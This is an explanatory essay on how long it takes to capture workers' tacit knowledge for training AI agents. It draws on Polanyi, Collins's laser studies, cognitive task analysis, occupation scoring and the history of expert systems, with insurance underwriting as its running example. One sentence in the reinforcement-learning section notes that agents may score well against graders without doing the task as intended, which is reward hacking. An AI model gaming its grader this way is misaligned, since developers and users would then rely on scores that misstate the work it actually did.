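# How Quickly Can Tacit Workplace Knowledge Be Captured to Train AI Agents?

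## What has to be captured, and when it counts as captured

Tacit knowledge is what a person can do or judge but cannot fully put into words, while explicit knowledge is what someone has written down or could readily state. Skilled jobs require both. An AI agent is a program, built around a language model, that carries out work on a computer by opening files, operating software and sending messages. Language models learn mostly from text, but much of workers' skill has never been written down. A developer who wants an agent to do a skilled job therefore has to get the missing knowledge from the people and firms that have it. Forecasting how long that takes requires first defining what knowledge is missing and what would show that the agent has acquired it.

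### Polanyi's definition

The idea goes back to Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy and wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* that "we can know more than we can tell". He had explained it at greater length some years earlier in *Tacit Knowing* (1962), using the example of a cyclist, who attends to the ride as a whole and relies on many small muscular adjustments without attending to them. Knowledge is tacit to the extent that a person cannot say what particulars they rely on. Switching attention to those particulars tends to wreck the performance, as when a batsman looks at the bat and misses the ball.

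Handing the cyclist the rule does not help. Polanyi (1964), in *The Structure of Tacit-Knowing*, spelled it out: a rider who tips over by an angle $\alpha$ at speed $v$ must steer into a curve on that side whose radius $r$ satisfies

$$r \propto \frac{v^2}{\alpha}$$

This is correct, but it doesn't help someone who cannot ride. Piore's *Tacit Knowledge and the Future of Work Debate* gives an office example, the staff of a large government agency who have wide discretion over their cases. They learn, largely without words, to use that discretion as their colleagues do, treating similar cases the same way.

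Observers can sometimes detect tacit knowledge that people cannot put into words. Polanyi cites a 1949 experiment in which the psychologists Lazarus and McCleary showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. The subjects soon began to anticipate the shock at the right syllables, yet could not name those syllables when questioned. Much of the hope of training agents on records of people at work rests on detecting such knowledge from outside, though the experimenters had an easier task because they had made up the rule themselves.

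Readers can use explicit knowledge only if they already understand a good deal. Polanyi's example is the medical textbook, whose lists of symptoms are useless to a student who has not learned to apply them at the bedside. He also held that all knowledge ultimately rests on tacit understanding. Even if that claim is too broad, an agent that has only the manual cannot yet do the job.

A commercial insurance underwriter, for example, decides whether to cover a business, at what price and on what terms. A broker sends her a submission containing an application form, a schedule of buildings and their uses, and several years of claims. She compares it with the insurer's guidelines, runs the rating software, asks the broker about any gaps, and then quotes, declines, or refers the case to someone senior if it exceeds her authority. The guidelines, rates and authority limits are explicit. It is harder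 to write down which omissions in a submission are ordinary sloppiness and which are warnings, or how far a capable safety manager makes up for a bad year of claims. Some of her knowledge is also local, meaning that it is of little use outside her firm, such as which brokers' figures need checking or which kinds of business her managers have become less willing to cover without yet changing the guidelines.

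### Why learning from examples changes the problem

For most of the history of computing, machines could not do office work that depended on tacit knowledge. Autor, a labour economist at MIT, argues in *AI Could Actually Help Rebuild The Middle Class* that computers were good at "routine" tasks, those that people could reduce to explicit steps. For anything else, a programmer had to specify every step, branch and exception, and the people who did the work could not supply them. Economists call this Polanyi's paradox. Attempts to interview experts and write their rules down for them ran into the same difficulty.

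A system that learns from examples doesn't need a programmer to state the rule. To teach it which omissions are suspicious, a developer can collect past submissions and what underwriters did about them, then adjust the model until its responses match theirs. Nobody in this process says what makes an omission suspicious, and perhaps nobody could. Autor concludes that AI is "remarkably effective at acquiring tacit knowledge". This is a change of position if Piore is right that Autor's 2014 paper on the paradox held that machines would never completely substitute for tacit knowledge. Other economists have taken a similar view. In slides from 2026, Talamas assigns codifiable mental work to ordinary business software and non-codifiable mental work to AI.

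A model can learn from recorded actions or scored attempts without the expert having to explain anything. Brookings' *Why gen AI can’t fully replace us (for now)* claims that AI can use tacit knowledge only after someone has extracted it and put it into words, but that holds only for models that learn solely from documents. The commentary draws on a review of 102 randomised trials of employment programmes, in which the measured features of the programmes and their settings explained about 30% of the spread in results. It suggests that practitioners' unrecorded skill accounts for part of the other 70%. This is weak support for the claim about words, because measurement error and missing variables also contribute to that 70%. The agent does still need a record of some kind. If the underwriter settles a doubt in a phone call that nobody records, the file shows her decision but not the reason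 for it.

Piore's own objection is more troublesome for a forecaster. He spent years watching factories install new equipment. Engineers ran it at first and gradually handed it over to operators with less schooling, who came to understand the work differently, had great trouble explaining what they did, and often altered the machines. Piore takes this to show that tacit knowledge grows from the work and from dealings between people, so an analyst who cuts a job into separate tasks will miss it. If he is right, a developer could collect excellent examples of every task on the underwriter's job description and still lack the tacit knowledge that connects them.

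### How an agent learns a job

Training begins with the prediction of text. The developer runs an enormous body of writing through the model and adjusts its internal numbers so that it gives a higher probability to each next word, or piece of a word, given the ones before. In symbols, training reduces

$$L = -\sum_t \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

where $x_t$ is the piece of text at position $t$. The model acquires the vocabulary of insurance this way, along with published guidance and the usual shape of a policy. What it mostly meets, though, is finished work. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) gives the example of financial models in Excel: a developer may hold plenty of completed spreadsheets and nothing that shows how an analyst built one, step by step.

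Demonstrations, which are step-by-step records of someone doing a task, fill that gap. Fine-tuning trains a model further on a smaller set of examples, here to make it imitate those steps. For underwriting, the record might include every document opened, every question to the broker and every change to the quote. Polanyi thought people learn crafts in much this way. The Polanyi Society's *Glossary of Polanyi's Terminology* quotes him on the apprentice who, by watching and copying the master, picks up even rules the master does not know he follows. Unlike a model learning from a recording, the apprentice can also interrupt and ask questions.

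The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the developer's software adjusts it according to its scores. This requires a training environment, which simulates a workplace, and a grader, which scores each attempt. Epoch AI, a research group, describes an environment that is a working copy of Excel, in which an agent has to build a pivot table of revenue by region. The grader compares the result with a reference solution. One such environment may support hundreds of tasks.

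*Agent-R²* (2026) describes both stages for office work. The researchers fine-tuned a small open model, Qwen3-4B, on about 3,000 examples drawn from filtered demonstrations, which they call "expert trajectories". They then trained it with reinforcement learning on 1,000 different tasks. A larger model scored the finished documents against a rubric, a list of things that good work must contain. The researchers gave this larger model slides and reports as images, and spreadsheets as formulas, recalculated values and pictures of the pages.

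To turn those scores into changes in the model, the researchers used a training algorithm called GRPO, which compares attempts with one another. The model tries the same task several times, and attempt $i$, with score $r_i$, gets the weight

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

where the mean and standard deviation run over the whole group of attempts. Training makes the steps of above-average attempts more likely and those of below-average attempts less so. With scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6, the last attempt gets a weight of about +1.4 and the first about −1.4. If all four score zero, there is no difference to learn from. This is one reason for putting demonstrations first: the model has to get somewhere on a task before practice can improve it.

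The expert's know-how enters this stage mainly through the grader. In *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026), experts write rubrics made of many small criteria, so that training can respond to the particular requirement a model missed and not only to the fact that it failed. This suits tacit knowledge up to a point, because an underwriter may recognise a bad quote without being able to explain how to write a good one, much as Polanyi's witness may pick a man out at an identification parade but not from a photograph. But she has to put the rubric into words, and the agent is not rewarded for anything she cannot turn into a criterion. The agent may also find ways to score well without doing the task as intended, which researchers call reward hacking.

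An agent can use some knowledge without being trained on it. It can read the firm's guidelines while it works, search old files, and keep notes on corrections from colleagues. Forethought judges that models already learn far more efficiently from material in their context than from training, though learning from context has some large weaknesses. This is the natural way for an underwriting agent to get most of the explicit knowledge and part of the local knowledge.

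Each step draws differently on three inputs: the know-how of skilled people, recorded data, and environments to work in.

| Step | Know-how | Data | Environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting text | Only what people have already written | Vast amounts of general text | None |
| Fine-tuning on demonstrations | Skilled performance of the task | Step-by-step records | Software that can record the steps |
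| Reinforcement learning | Choice of tasks, reference answers, rubrics | Realistic starting files | A simulated workplace with a grader |
| Reading and remembering at work | Colleagues' corrections and answers | The firm's manuals and past cases | Access to the firm's own systems |

### When the clock starts and stops

Capture means obtaining know-how in a form that lets an agent do the work to the required standard. The question to forecast is how many months pass between the day a developer starts seeking the material for a named job and the day an agent first does that job as well as a fully trained worker, on cases the agent has never seen.

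The clock starts when a developer first seeks a firm's permission, because the firm may take a year to agree, or may refuse, and a clock that started at the first recording would leave that year out. Published estimates often start at a different point. Forethought calculates that if 1,000 people in a job recorded their work, four months would yield about 300 years of experience, and guesses that AI would learn to do most work in competitive industries within a year. The four months cover only collection and assume that the whole world cooperates. Both estimates also start after a hypothetical burst of automated AI research has produced methods that learn from about as few examples as people need. They may be sound under those assumptions, but an insurer could not use them to estimate how long the job would take a developer who started this month with present methods.

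A worker is fully trained when her employer lets her handle ordinary cases alone, subject to the usual checks, even if colleagues are better at the job. The underwriting agent meets this standard when its quotes, terms and refusals stand up to senior review as often as hers do, and it refers about as many cases upward as she does. An agent that referred half its files would not qualify, however well it handled the rest. The agent must also carry cases through from submission to decision, because Piore's argument gives good reason to doubt that passing tests on separate tasks shows it can do the whole job. The cases must be real, so a high score in a practice environment does not count as capture. Serôdio, in *Is AI the new breadwinner?*, suspects that the gap between performing in controlled conditions and performing reliably in the world is wider than benchmark scores imply.

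The answer also depends on how broadly "job" is defined. It could mean one task, such as summarising a claims history. It could mean all of an underwriter's work at a single insurer, which a developer might capture by training on the firm's records under an exclusive agreement. Forethought expects that approach to be slower than pooling records from many firms. Or it could mean the whole occupation, which an agent has captured when it can join an insurer whose files it has never seen and reach the standard with no more introduction than an experienced new hire would get. The gap between workplaces can be large. Serôdio reports that when chipmakers move a process to a new plant with identical equipment and written procedures, the share of usable chips can start out tens of percentage points lower. He attributes the shortfall to know-how that stayed behind with the engineers.

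A job can also change after an agent has learned it. Piore recalls the Swedish ironworks at Horndal, where productivity rose by about 2% a year for 15 years without new investment, which the economist Kenneth Arrow attributed to learning on the job. Any claim that a job has been captured therefore needs a date, and the agent needs to be tested on recent cases.

Know-how can count as captured before firms use the agent. An insurer might hold back for legal reasons or because it is slow to act. Capture alone also doesn't determine what happens to underwriters. *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) compares accounting clerks with inventory clerks, two occupations full of routine tasks that computers could take over. Accounting clerks' wages later rose by 39% while their employment fell by 32%, whereas inventory clerks' wages fell by 13% and their employment grew by 175%.

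## Estimating how much of a job its workers cannot explain

A forecaster can sort a job's know-how by how hard it is to obtain, then estimate how much of the work depends on each part. This is more useful than a single figure for how tacit the job is, because some unexplained know-how is easier to obtain than the rest. An underwriter, for example, cannot explain some of her know-how at all, but she has left other parts unsaid only because nobody asked the right question, and a developer can get those by careful interviewing.

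### Collins's three kinds, and the laser builders

Since the early 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins has studied how people pass on skills that they have not written down. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, he sorts this knowledge into three kinds. Relational tacit knowledge goes unsaid because of circumstances, such as when someone is keeping a secret or doesn't realise what the other person needs to hear. Somatic tacit knowledge is bodily, like knowing how to balance on a bicycle. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community, and newcomers pick it up by taking part. In Collins's example, machines can do much of a master baker's work, but judging how far a loaf may fall short and still be acceptable takes collective knowledge. He thinks people could in principle spell out the relational and somatic kinds, but he sees no way at present to spell out the collective kind.

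All three feel alike to a person who lacks them, because the person always has to spend time with someone who has the knowledge. This was true in Collins's first study, *The TEA Set* (1974), which followed physicists trying to copy the TEA laser, a gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory had announced the laser in early 1970. In the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, and interviewed members of all seven. He later interviewed at the five North American laboratories involved in passing the technique to Britain.

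Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned one with a working laser, or had taken on someone from it. Visits often failed at first because the hosts didn't know which features mattered either. In Physics Today's *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*, Collins gives the example of the wire from a heavy capacitor to the top electrode, which had to be short. Visitors copied the metal frame that held the capacitor close to the electrode. People working from a circuit diagram naturally put the capacitor on the bench, and the longer wire stopped the laser from working.

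Anyone who knows that detail matters can state it in one sentence, and Collins now classes much of what the laser builders knew as relational. Builders also lost time trying to achieve precision they did not need. One laboratory received equations for the shape of the electrodes and the impression that they had to be machined very precisely, and it could not make them. An American laboratory used lengths of aluminium banister rail with complete success. Collins estimated that sharing this would have saved perhaps six months and £2,000.

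Documents would probably fail less badly in underwriting than they did in the laser case. The early laser papers were written mostly to claim priority, and a member of the Canadian team told Collins that such articles never contained enough for others to repeat the work. An insurer's training manual is meant to instruct. But even good instructions didn't remove the need for contact. When a later article gave scale drawings and part numbers, one American group still began by phoning the authors to check the tolerances.

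*Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) describes a transfer with clearer dates. For about 20 years, a Moscow team had reported that sapphire crystals kept vibrating far longer than anyone in the West could measure. Physicists from Glasgow spent a week in Moscow in the summer of 1998, and a Russian colleague then spent a week in Glasgow, but they did not reproduce the result. He returned in 1999, and they succeeded after another week, which included about 90 hours in the laboratory. One of the Glasgow team later repeated the result at Stanford with no Russian present. The transfer took about three weeks of working side by side, spread over a year.

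Collins also lists reasons besides secrecy why such contact works. The two parties may be paying attention to different variables, some things are easy to point at but hard to describe, and an expert may do something important without realising that it matters. A good interviewer can deal with the first problem, but only a record of the work will show a step the expert doesn't know she takes.

Underwriting is desk work, so little of it is somatic. The knowledge most likely to be collective is a sense of what terms brokers and other insurers would consider reasonable this year. Whether such knowledge belongs to a group is disputed. *Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge* (2013) argues that Collins's evidence shows only that people learn by dealing with one another. If so, individuals hold the knowledge, and an AI agent might learn it from records of enough dealings between underwriters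 and brokers. Progress in language models gives this view some support. In 2001 Collins used the ability to form acceptable phrases in one's native language as his example of something people learn only through apprenticeship and unconscious imitation, and language models can now do it after training on text. But one insurer's files provide much less training data than the world's writing.

### What nobody has paid to write down

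Economists approach the same question through cost. In *The Explicit Economics of Knowledge Codification and Tacitness*, Cowan, David and Foray (2000) objected that their colleagues used "tacit" too loosely, often for anything not written down. Their scheme, as Kimble describes it in *Knowledge management, codification and tacit knowledge*, separates knowledge people have already articulated, knowledge they could articulate but haven't, and knowledge nobody can articulate, which the three economists set aside as "not very interesting". Whether anyone writes down what they could articulate depends on the costs and benefits of doing so.

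Knowledge that workers could explain can look tacit for two reasons. The group may have a "codebook", the economists' term for an authoritative record of its rules, that members know so well they never open it, so an observer who sees no manual credits them with intuition. Or the group may have no codebook, often because everyone agrees about the work and nobody has needed a ruling. A developer should therefore ask for old rating manuals and training notes before paying for interviews, since some of an underwriter's apparent instinct may come from a manual she memorised 15 years ago.

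Writing a first codebook is expensive because people must agree on concepts and terms before they can record any rules, and Kimble notes that costs rise where they disagree. Adding to an existing codebook is cheaper, but somebody has to keep it consistent and up to date. That upkeep may never end where the knowledge keeps changing, as with a market's appetite for risk.

Johnson, Lorenz and Lundvall (2002), in *Why all this fuss about codified and tacit knowledge?*, objected that Cowan and his colleagues had failed to distinguish knowledge of facts from knowledge of how to do things, that people can rarely write down a whole body of knowledge without losing some of it, and that writing things down isn't always progress. Kimble adds that Xerox's early knowledge-management projects recorded how the company thought people should work and ignored what staff actually did, which later turned out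 to be vital.

These objections make it risky to assume that a rule has been captured just because it appears in a document. They matter less when the economists' scheme is used for budgeting. A forecaster can estimate what the interviews and writing will cost, then give the finished document to someone without the skill and see whether that person can do the work.

### Cognitive task analysis

The established way to get at sayable but unsaid knowledge is cognitive task analysis, a set of interview and observation methods for finding out what experts notice and decide as well as what they visibly do. The website Global Cognition passes on a count of more than 100 versions by Richard Clark, of the University of Southern California, and colleagues. Most go through similar stages, which for underwriting would look like this:

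1. The analyst reads the guidelines, the rating manual and a batch of closed files, to avoid spending interviews on what the firm has already written.
2. An experienced underwriter breaks the task into a handful of steps and marks the ones that take hard thinking.
3. The analyst works through the marked steps using real cases. What did you notice first? What would a trainee have missed? When did you last depart from the guideline, and why? They may also go through a closed file together, stopping at each decision.
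4. The analyst turns the transcripts into a list of actions, decisions and cues, compares lists from several underwriters, and takes the disagreements back to them.
5. The analyst puts the result into the form its users need. For an AI agent that might be written instructions, a rubric or a set of test cases.

An insurer may not need psychologists for this. Militello (2026) describes developing a simplified version of the method, published in 1998, for practitioners who had never studied cognitive psychology.

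Surgical studies give an idea of the scale. *Stepwise development of a simulation environment for operating room teams* applies the method to vertebroplasty, in which a surgeon injects cement into a damaged vertebra. The researchers found six main steps, with 21 sub-steps for surgeons, 20 for nurses and 22 for anaesthetists. Surgeons and nurses had 18 sub-steps in common, but anaesthetists shared only five with either. Interviewing only the surgeons would have missed most of the anaesthetists' work. An analyst who talked only to underwriters might miss what claims handlers know. The *Joint EAES-SAGES framework for developing procedure-specific surgical quality assessment tools* allows about three to six months for one procedure, typically with more than 15 experts. Commercial underwriting probably contains several tasks of that size, though different analysts could study them at the same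 time.

Interviews fail when experts do not know which cues they use. Commoncog's *The Tricky Thing About Creating Training Programs* quotes the researcher Peter Fadde on tennis players who watched videos of a serve that cut to black before the racket met the ball. Experts could still name the type of serve about 85% of the time, while novices' performance dropped off. The experts couldn't say what they were looking at and, if pressed, started making things up. Researchers identified the cues by masking parts of the picture. Hiding the racket hardly affected the experts' performance, but hiding the lower half of the server's body made it much worse.

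An insurer could do the same with closed files by removing the broker's name from some copies and the safety manager's letter from others, then checking which removals change the decisions. This would show which information underwriters rely on, though not how they weigh it.

### How much experts leave out

*The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) measured how much three experts left out when teaching a cricothyrotomy, an emergency opening of the airway through the neck. The researchers filmed the lessons and compared them with a list of 46 steps they had compiled through cognitive task analysis. On average the experts left out 71% of the clinical knowledge, 51% of the actions and 73% of the decisions. In interviews afterwards they described 44% of the steps unprompted and 66% with prompting.

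Experts explained their decisions least completely, which is discouraging for underwriting, where most of the work is making decisions. Even under skilled questioning, each expert missed about a third of the steps, so a developer needs several experts per task. The steps they miss will overlap, since people with the same training tend to take the same things for granted.

Clark and colleagues compared methods on another operation, inserting a tube that temporarily carries blood past a damaged artery in the thigh. In *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures*, they report that cognitive task analysis was about 70% more complete than surgeons' unaided descriptions. It would be easy to misread this as surgeons leaving out 70%. If the method yields a fraction $g$ more than free recall, then free recall left out

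$$o = \frac{g}{1+g} = \frac{0.7}{1.7} \approx 41\%$$

of what the method found.

The two studies therefore put the unprompted omission rate, $o$, at roughly 40% to 55%, and a forecaster can use that range to correct the count from a first round of interviews. If underwriters mention $n$ unwritten rules without prompting, they could eventually state about $n/(1-o)$. For example, if they mention 30, they could eventually state about 50 to 70.

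This correction is rough, since one of the studies had only three experts and both concerned surgery, which depends heavily on manual skill. An insurer would do better to measure its own omission rate by comparing each underwriter's first unprompted list with the final list pooled from all of them. Omission rates would still understate how much experts leave out, whatever the sample size, because the researchers built their complete lists from what experts eventually said. Anything that no expert could put into words is missing from those lists, so it is never counted as an omission.

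### Scores for whole occupations

Interviewing is slow, and a forecaster comparing hundreds of jobs needs something quicker. Several researchers start from O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database that describes about 900 occupations through some 19,000 short task statements. In *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, Schaal (2025) had three language models score each task from 0 to 2 on four properties, one of them tacit knowledge. A 0 means the task needs a great deal of tacit knowledge, and a 2 means it needs very little. In the examples given to the models, entering data from paper forms scores 2, coordinating services for an event scores 1, and inspecting a venue scores 0, because customers leave requirements unstated and venues try to hide their faults. Schaal then averaged the scores by occupation, counting core tasks double.

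The instructions define tacit knowledge as judgement, intuition and skills that are hard to articulate, but then ask the models whether entry-level workers usually do the task or whether it takes years of training and seniority. The score therefore largely measures seniority, which can differ from tacit knowledge. A senior manager may approve payments by a written rule, while a new receptionist may calm angry visitors in a way she could never explain. Schaal also finds that better-paid occupations need more tacit knowledge, which is less surprising if the score mainly picks out senior work.

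Ratings from two of the three models were closely correlated (0.81), and disagreement was lowest on tacit knowledge. This shows that the models interpreted the instructions in the same way, but their ratings could still be wrong about the jobs. Schaal acknowledges that a direct check by human raters would make the scores more credible.

An average also hides the differences between tasks, which matter most to a forecaster. An occupation with one core task scored 0 and another scored 2 gets the same average as one with two tasks scored 1, though half of the first occupation's work may be easy to capture and the other half very hard. The scores can't be converted into the number of months capture would take, and they don't measure local knowledge, because O\*NET describes occupations across the whole country. But they are good enough for choosing which tasks to examine first.

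*Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (Dominski, Boes and Lee, 2026) used a language model to split the 19,281 tasks into 99,157 subtasks and estimate each one's share of the task's time. The subtasks of preparing a tax return, for example, are gathering documents, computing taxable income, entering data, reviewing the return, talking to the client and authorising the filing. Three models then judged, among other things, whether a person keeps an advantage on each subtask because it requires physical presence, personal trust, legal authority or tacit expert judgement.

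That question combines four obstacles, only one of which is missing know-how. An agent might know how to complete a tax return but lack the authority to sign it. The time-weighted subtasks are still worth using, but with a narrower question for people who do the job.

### Training time as a check

Official estimates of training time provide a check that doesn't depend on how tacit knowledge is defined. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics classifies occupations by how long a new worker needs on the job to become competent. It puts insurance underwriters in the moderate-term class, which means more than one month and up to a year of training after a bachelor's degree. O\*NET's broader measure, specific vocational preparation, also counts relevant education and earlier experience. It puts underwriters in the two-to-four-year band.

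These figures would cast doubt on an analyst's breakdown which implied that nearly everything an underwriter knows is in the manual, because if that were so, a graduate who can read the manual should be useful within weeks. They are weaker evidence that much of the job is tacit, since a trainee may spend months memorising explicit rules or waiting for annual events, such as the renewal of a large account. Training time also describes how fast people learn. An agent might need far more examples than a person but still get through them sooner.

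An insurer's records of when it raised each trainee's authority limit provide better evidence. It raises the limit when it judges that the trainee can handle a harder class of case alone, so the dates show which parts of the work take longest to learn.

### Dividing up the underwriter's job

Three questions are enough to sort each piece of know-how, provided the analyst asks them in order.

A piece of knowledge is a written rule if the firm has recorded it where a new employee would find it. Examples are the list of excluded trades and the size of policy that needs a senior signature.

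The analyst should ask whether the knowledge would still hold at another insurer. If not, it is local knowledge, such as which brokers' figures need checking. Commoncog gives an example from interviews with US Marines about roadside bombs. In one town, a rug hanging over a balcony meant an attack that evening, which was useless to know anywhere else. But the Marines also learned that a bomber needs some marker on the road to time the explosion, and this held everywhere they went, though the marker varied. The analyst should likewise ask why a particular broker's figures need checking, because the answer may be a general rule about brokers.

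A colleague can test whether underwriters have stated a rule well enough for someone else to use by applying it to old files. If the results match the original decisions about as often as two underwriters match each other, the rule was unspoken but can be put into words. One such rule might be that when a form asks for five years of claims and the broker sends three, the underwriter should ask about the other two. If the stated rule does clearly worse, the part it misses is judgement learned from cases, such as how far a capable safety manager makes up for a bad year.

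The table applies this to the underwriter's five main tasks. The percentages are invented to show the arithmetic, and an insurer would replace them with figures from work diaries and interviews.

| Task | Share of her time | Written rules | Sayable rules | Judgement from cases | Local knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking the submission | 25% | 60% | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Assessing the risk | 25% | 20% | 25% | 45% | 10% |
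| Setting price and terms | 20% | 50% | 20% | 20% | 10% |
| Dealing with the broker | 20% | 10% | 25% | 30% | 35% |
| Quoting, declining or referring | 10% | 30% | 20% | 20% | 30% |
| **Whole job, weighted by time** | **100%** | **35%** | **22%** | **26%** | **17%** |

On these figures, 65% of the work depends on unwritten knowledge, but only 26% depends on judgement that the underwriter cannot explain. Two underwriters should fill in the table separately, and where their answers differ, the forecaster should use both numbers as a range.

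To estimate how much of the job an agent could take over, the analyst should count files as well as calculate the shares. Almost every file passes through all five tasks, so an agent that has everything except the judgement will be unable to finish any file that needs it. If half the files are routine, meaning they need no judgement from cases, the agent could complete that half, but only if it can tell which files are routine. Recognising an unusual submission may be one of the things underwriters find hardest to explain.

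## What expert systems showed about interviewing experts

From the mid-1960s to the early 1990s, researchers and then companies interviewed skilled people and tried to put their judgement into programs called expert systems. It was the largest attempt until then to transfer expertise to computers. Some of the builders recorded their hours, so forecasters can use the episode to estimate how quickly knowledge can be captured, as well as to learn what can go wrong.

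### How builders turned interviews into rules

One of the best-documented expert systems is MYCIN, which a Stanford team began in 1972 to advise doctors on bacterial infections and antibiotics. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* describes the system's two main parts. The knowledge base held medical knowledge, mostly as if-then rules, and the inference engine linked the rules to reach a conclusion. Because these parts were separate, the team could add a rule without rewriting the program.

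The rules came from conversations between doctors and a "knowledge engineer", a programmer who had learned enough of the subject to ask sensible questions. They first had to agree on terms and on what the program should do. After that, according to the team's chapter *Knowledge Engineering*, they worked in a cycle:

1. The expert tells the engineer which rules to add or change.
2. The engineer edits the knowledge base.
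3. The engineer reruns old cases to see whether the change has spoiled anything.
4. If it has, the two of them discuss the problem and go back to the first step.
5. The expert tries new cases until the program gets something wrong.
6. If a substantial number of new cases go well, they stop. Otherwise they begin again.

Rule 200, an early example, reads roughly as follows. If the organism is a rod-shaped, Gram-negative bacterium (one that shows a particular result when stained), lives without oxygen, came from the patient's blood and probably entered through the gut, then it is probably *Bacteroides*, with certainty 0.9. That number, the certainty factor, approximates

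$$CF \approx \frac{P(h \mid e) - P(h)}{1 - P(h)}$$

where $h$ is the conclusion and $e$ the evidence. A factor of 0.9 closes nine-tenths of the gap between the doctor's earlier belief and certainty, so a 20% suspicion becomes 92%.

A rule like this fails on exceptions that nobody thought to mention. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, once told MYCIN that a sample of amniotic fluid had come from a male patient. The program accepted it, although *Major Lessons from This Work*, the team's retrospective, shows that MYCIN had a rule that male patients are not pregnant. No doctor would think to warn a colleague about such a sample.

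Underwriting rules have the same problem. The rule about asking a broker for missing years of claims fails if the form requests five years and the business opened three years ago. An engineer could add "unless the business is younger than five years", but that would fail when a new company has taken over an old one's premises and staff. Real procedures are full of such clauses. Gaines (2000), in *Knowledge Science and Technology*, recalls an experiment in encoding an oil company's procedure manual, in which rules with exceptions were the most natural form.

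### Feigenbaum's bottleneck, and what the hours show

Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist who led much of the early work, held that a program's performance depends far more on the amount of subject knowledge it contains than on the sophistication of its reasoning. If he was right, the slow step is getting the knowledge into the program, which he called the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. In his account, the most valuable part of expertise is the private rules of thumb that experts build up from experience and seldom notice using. An engineer has to draw these out one by one, usually by working through cases. PUFF, a program for interpreting lung-function tests, used 55 rules from one specialist, none of which appeared in textbooks of the time.

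Many people working on expert systems came to blame the bottleneck for the field's disappointments. *Knowledge Acquisition*, a page about the computer scientist Tom Gruber's work, calls it the main reason companies instead built their software on ordinary databases, which were much easier to set up and maintain.

The recorded hours suggest that interviewing was fairly quick. In *Experience Using EMYCIN*, Bennett and Engelmore give figures for two systems that reused MYCIN's inference engine. SACON advised engineers on how to set up a program that simulates stress in structures such as aircraft wings. Working out its rules took about two months of the expert's time, and entering and testing them took about as long again. That came to four hours for each of the first 170 rules and about two hours for each further one. An engineer needed a year's experience to use all the simulation program's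 options well, so spending a few months to capture advice on using it seems worthwhile. CLOT, which diagnosed bleeding disorders, took 60 person-hours for about 60 rules.

Both figures understate the time needed. The SACON estimate leaves out meetings and defining the problem. CLOT's rules came from a third-year medical student, and no senior physician had corrected them. Even so, one to four hours per rule is not much, but builders could not foresee how many rules they would need.

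### Four large systems

MYCIN grew to roughly 500 rules. In a blind test on ten meningitis cases, eight outside specialists judged its recommended treatment acceptable 65% of the time, compared with 42.5% to 62.5% for five members of Stanford's medical faculty. The team had meant to test it on hospital wards but never did, and retired its infectious-disease knowledge in 1978. Doctors had to type answers to 50 or 60 questions per consultation, and *Major Lessons from This Work* acknowledges that they would rather have phoned a specialist.

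INTERNIST-1 was far broader, covering all of general internal medicine. *A History of the INTERNIST-1 and Quick Medical Reference (QMR) Computer-Assisted Diagnosis* (Miller, 2010), written by one of the system's developers, describes how the project began in Pittsburgh in the early 1970s, when the computer scientist Harry Pople had Jack Myers, a celebrated diagnostician, think aloud over difficult cases. Their first version reasoned from the causes of disease, and they abandoned it after a year because its running time grew exponentially with the number of findings in a case.

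Myers then decided not to be the main source of the knowledge, despite his photographic memory. A symptom or test result went into a disease's profile only if two independent groups had reported it. A contributor read 50 to 250 articles for each disease, which took two to four weeks of full-time work. The literature also provided a score for how often each finding occurred in the disease. Clinical judgement was used mostly for another score, from 0 to 5, for how strongly the finding pointed to the disease. Myers and other senior clinicians supplied most of these scores, and the work became easier once half the profiles existed, because they could compare new scores with existing ones.

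Building and maintaining the knowledge base took about 50 person-years. Miller and colleagues put its successor, Quick Medical Reference or QMR, at about 600 disorders with an average of 85 findings each. That makes

$$\frac{50 \times 2{,}000 \text{ hours}}{600 \times 85 \text{ entries}} \approx 2 \text{ hours per entry}$$

which falls inside the range for SACON and CLOT. The agreement is partly luck, since a line in a disease profile is not the same thing as a rule, but it makes the one-to-four-hour figure more believable for a large project.

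On 19 hard published cases, INTERNIST-1 found 25 of 43 confirmed diagnoses. The patients' own doctors had found 28, and the specialists who discussed the cases in print found 35. To do better, the program needed data on how illnesses develop over time and how severe each finding was, which the literature seldom recorded consistently. Myers remarked that he had already put a person-decade into the knowledge base and did not have another person-century left for the new design. QMR went on sale in the 1990s as a quicker reference tool for doctors, but sales eventually faltered and it is no longer on the market. Miller suspects that buyers got too little training in what it could do.

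Digital Equipment Corporation, a minicomputer maker, used an expert system called XCON to work out how the parts of each computer order fitted together. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University began writing it in 1978, and Digital put it to work in 1980 with about 750 rules. By 1987 it had more than 6,000, and Digital's staff were updating about half of them each year as the product range changed. XCON had processed about 80,000 orders by 1986, with 95% to 98% accuracy, and saved an estimated $25 million a year. Digital still relied on it at the end of the 1980s.

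Cyc was meant to record everyday knowledge, such as the fact that people stay dead once they have died, rather than the knowledge of a single occupation. Douglas Lenat began the project in 1984 so that other programs would stop making mistakes like the one about amniotic fluid. In 1986 he estimated that it would take 250,000 rules and 350 person-years, or just under three hours a rule. After more than 1,000 person-years of work, Cyc held about 25 million rules and assertions. Many of these are simple facts, so the count is not comparable with MYCIN's, but Lenat's first estimate was still far too low. A company he founded sold Cyc for particular uses, but Cyc never became the general foundation for AI that he had planned. Language models have since learned much of the same everyday knowledge from text.

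### How long the commercial systems lasted

By the mid-1980s, companies were building their own expert systems. In 1985, market analysts forecast that the AI industry would grow from $719 million that year to more than $4 billion in 1990, according to figures Gaines reproduces. The market was actually about a tenth of the predicted size.

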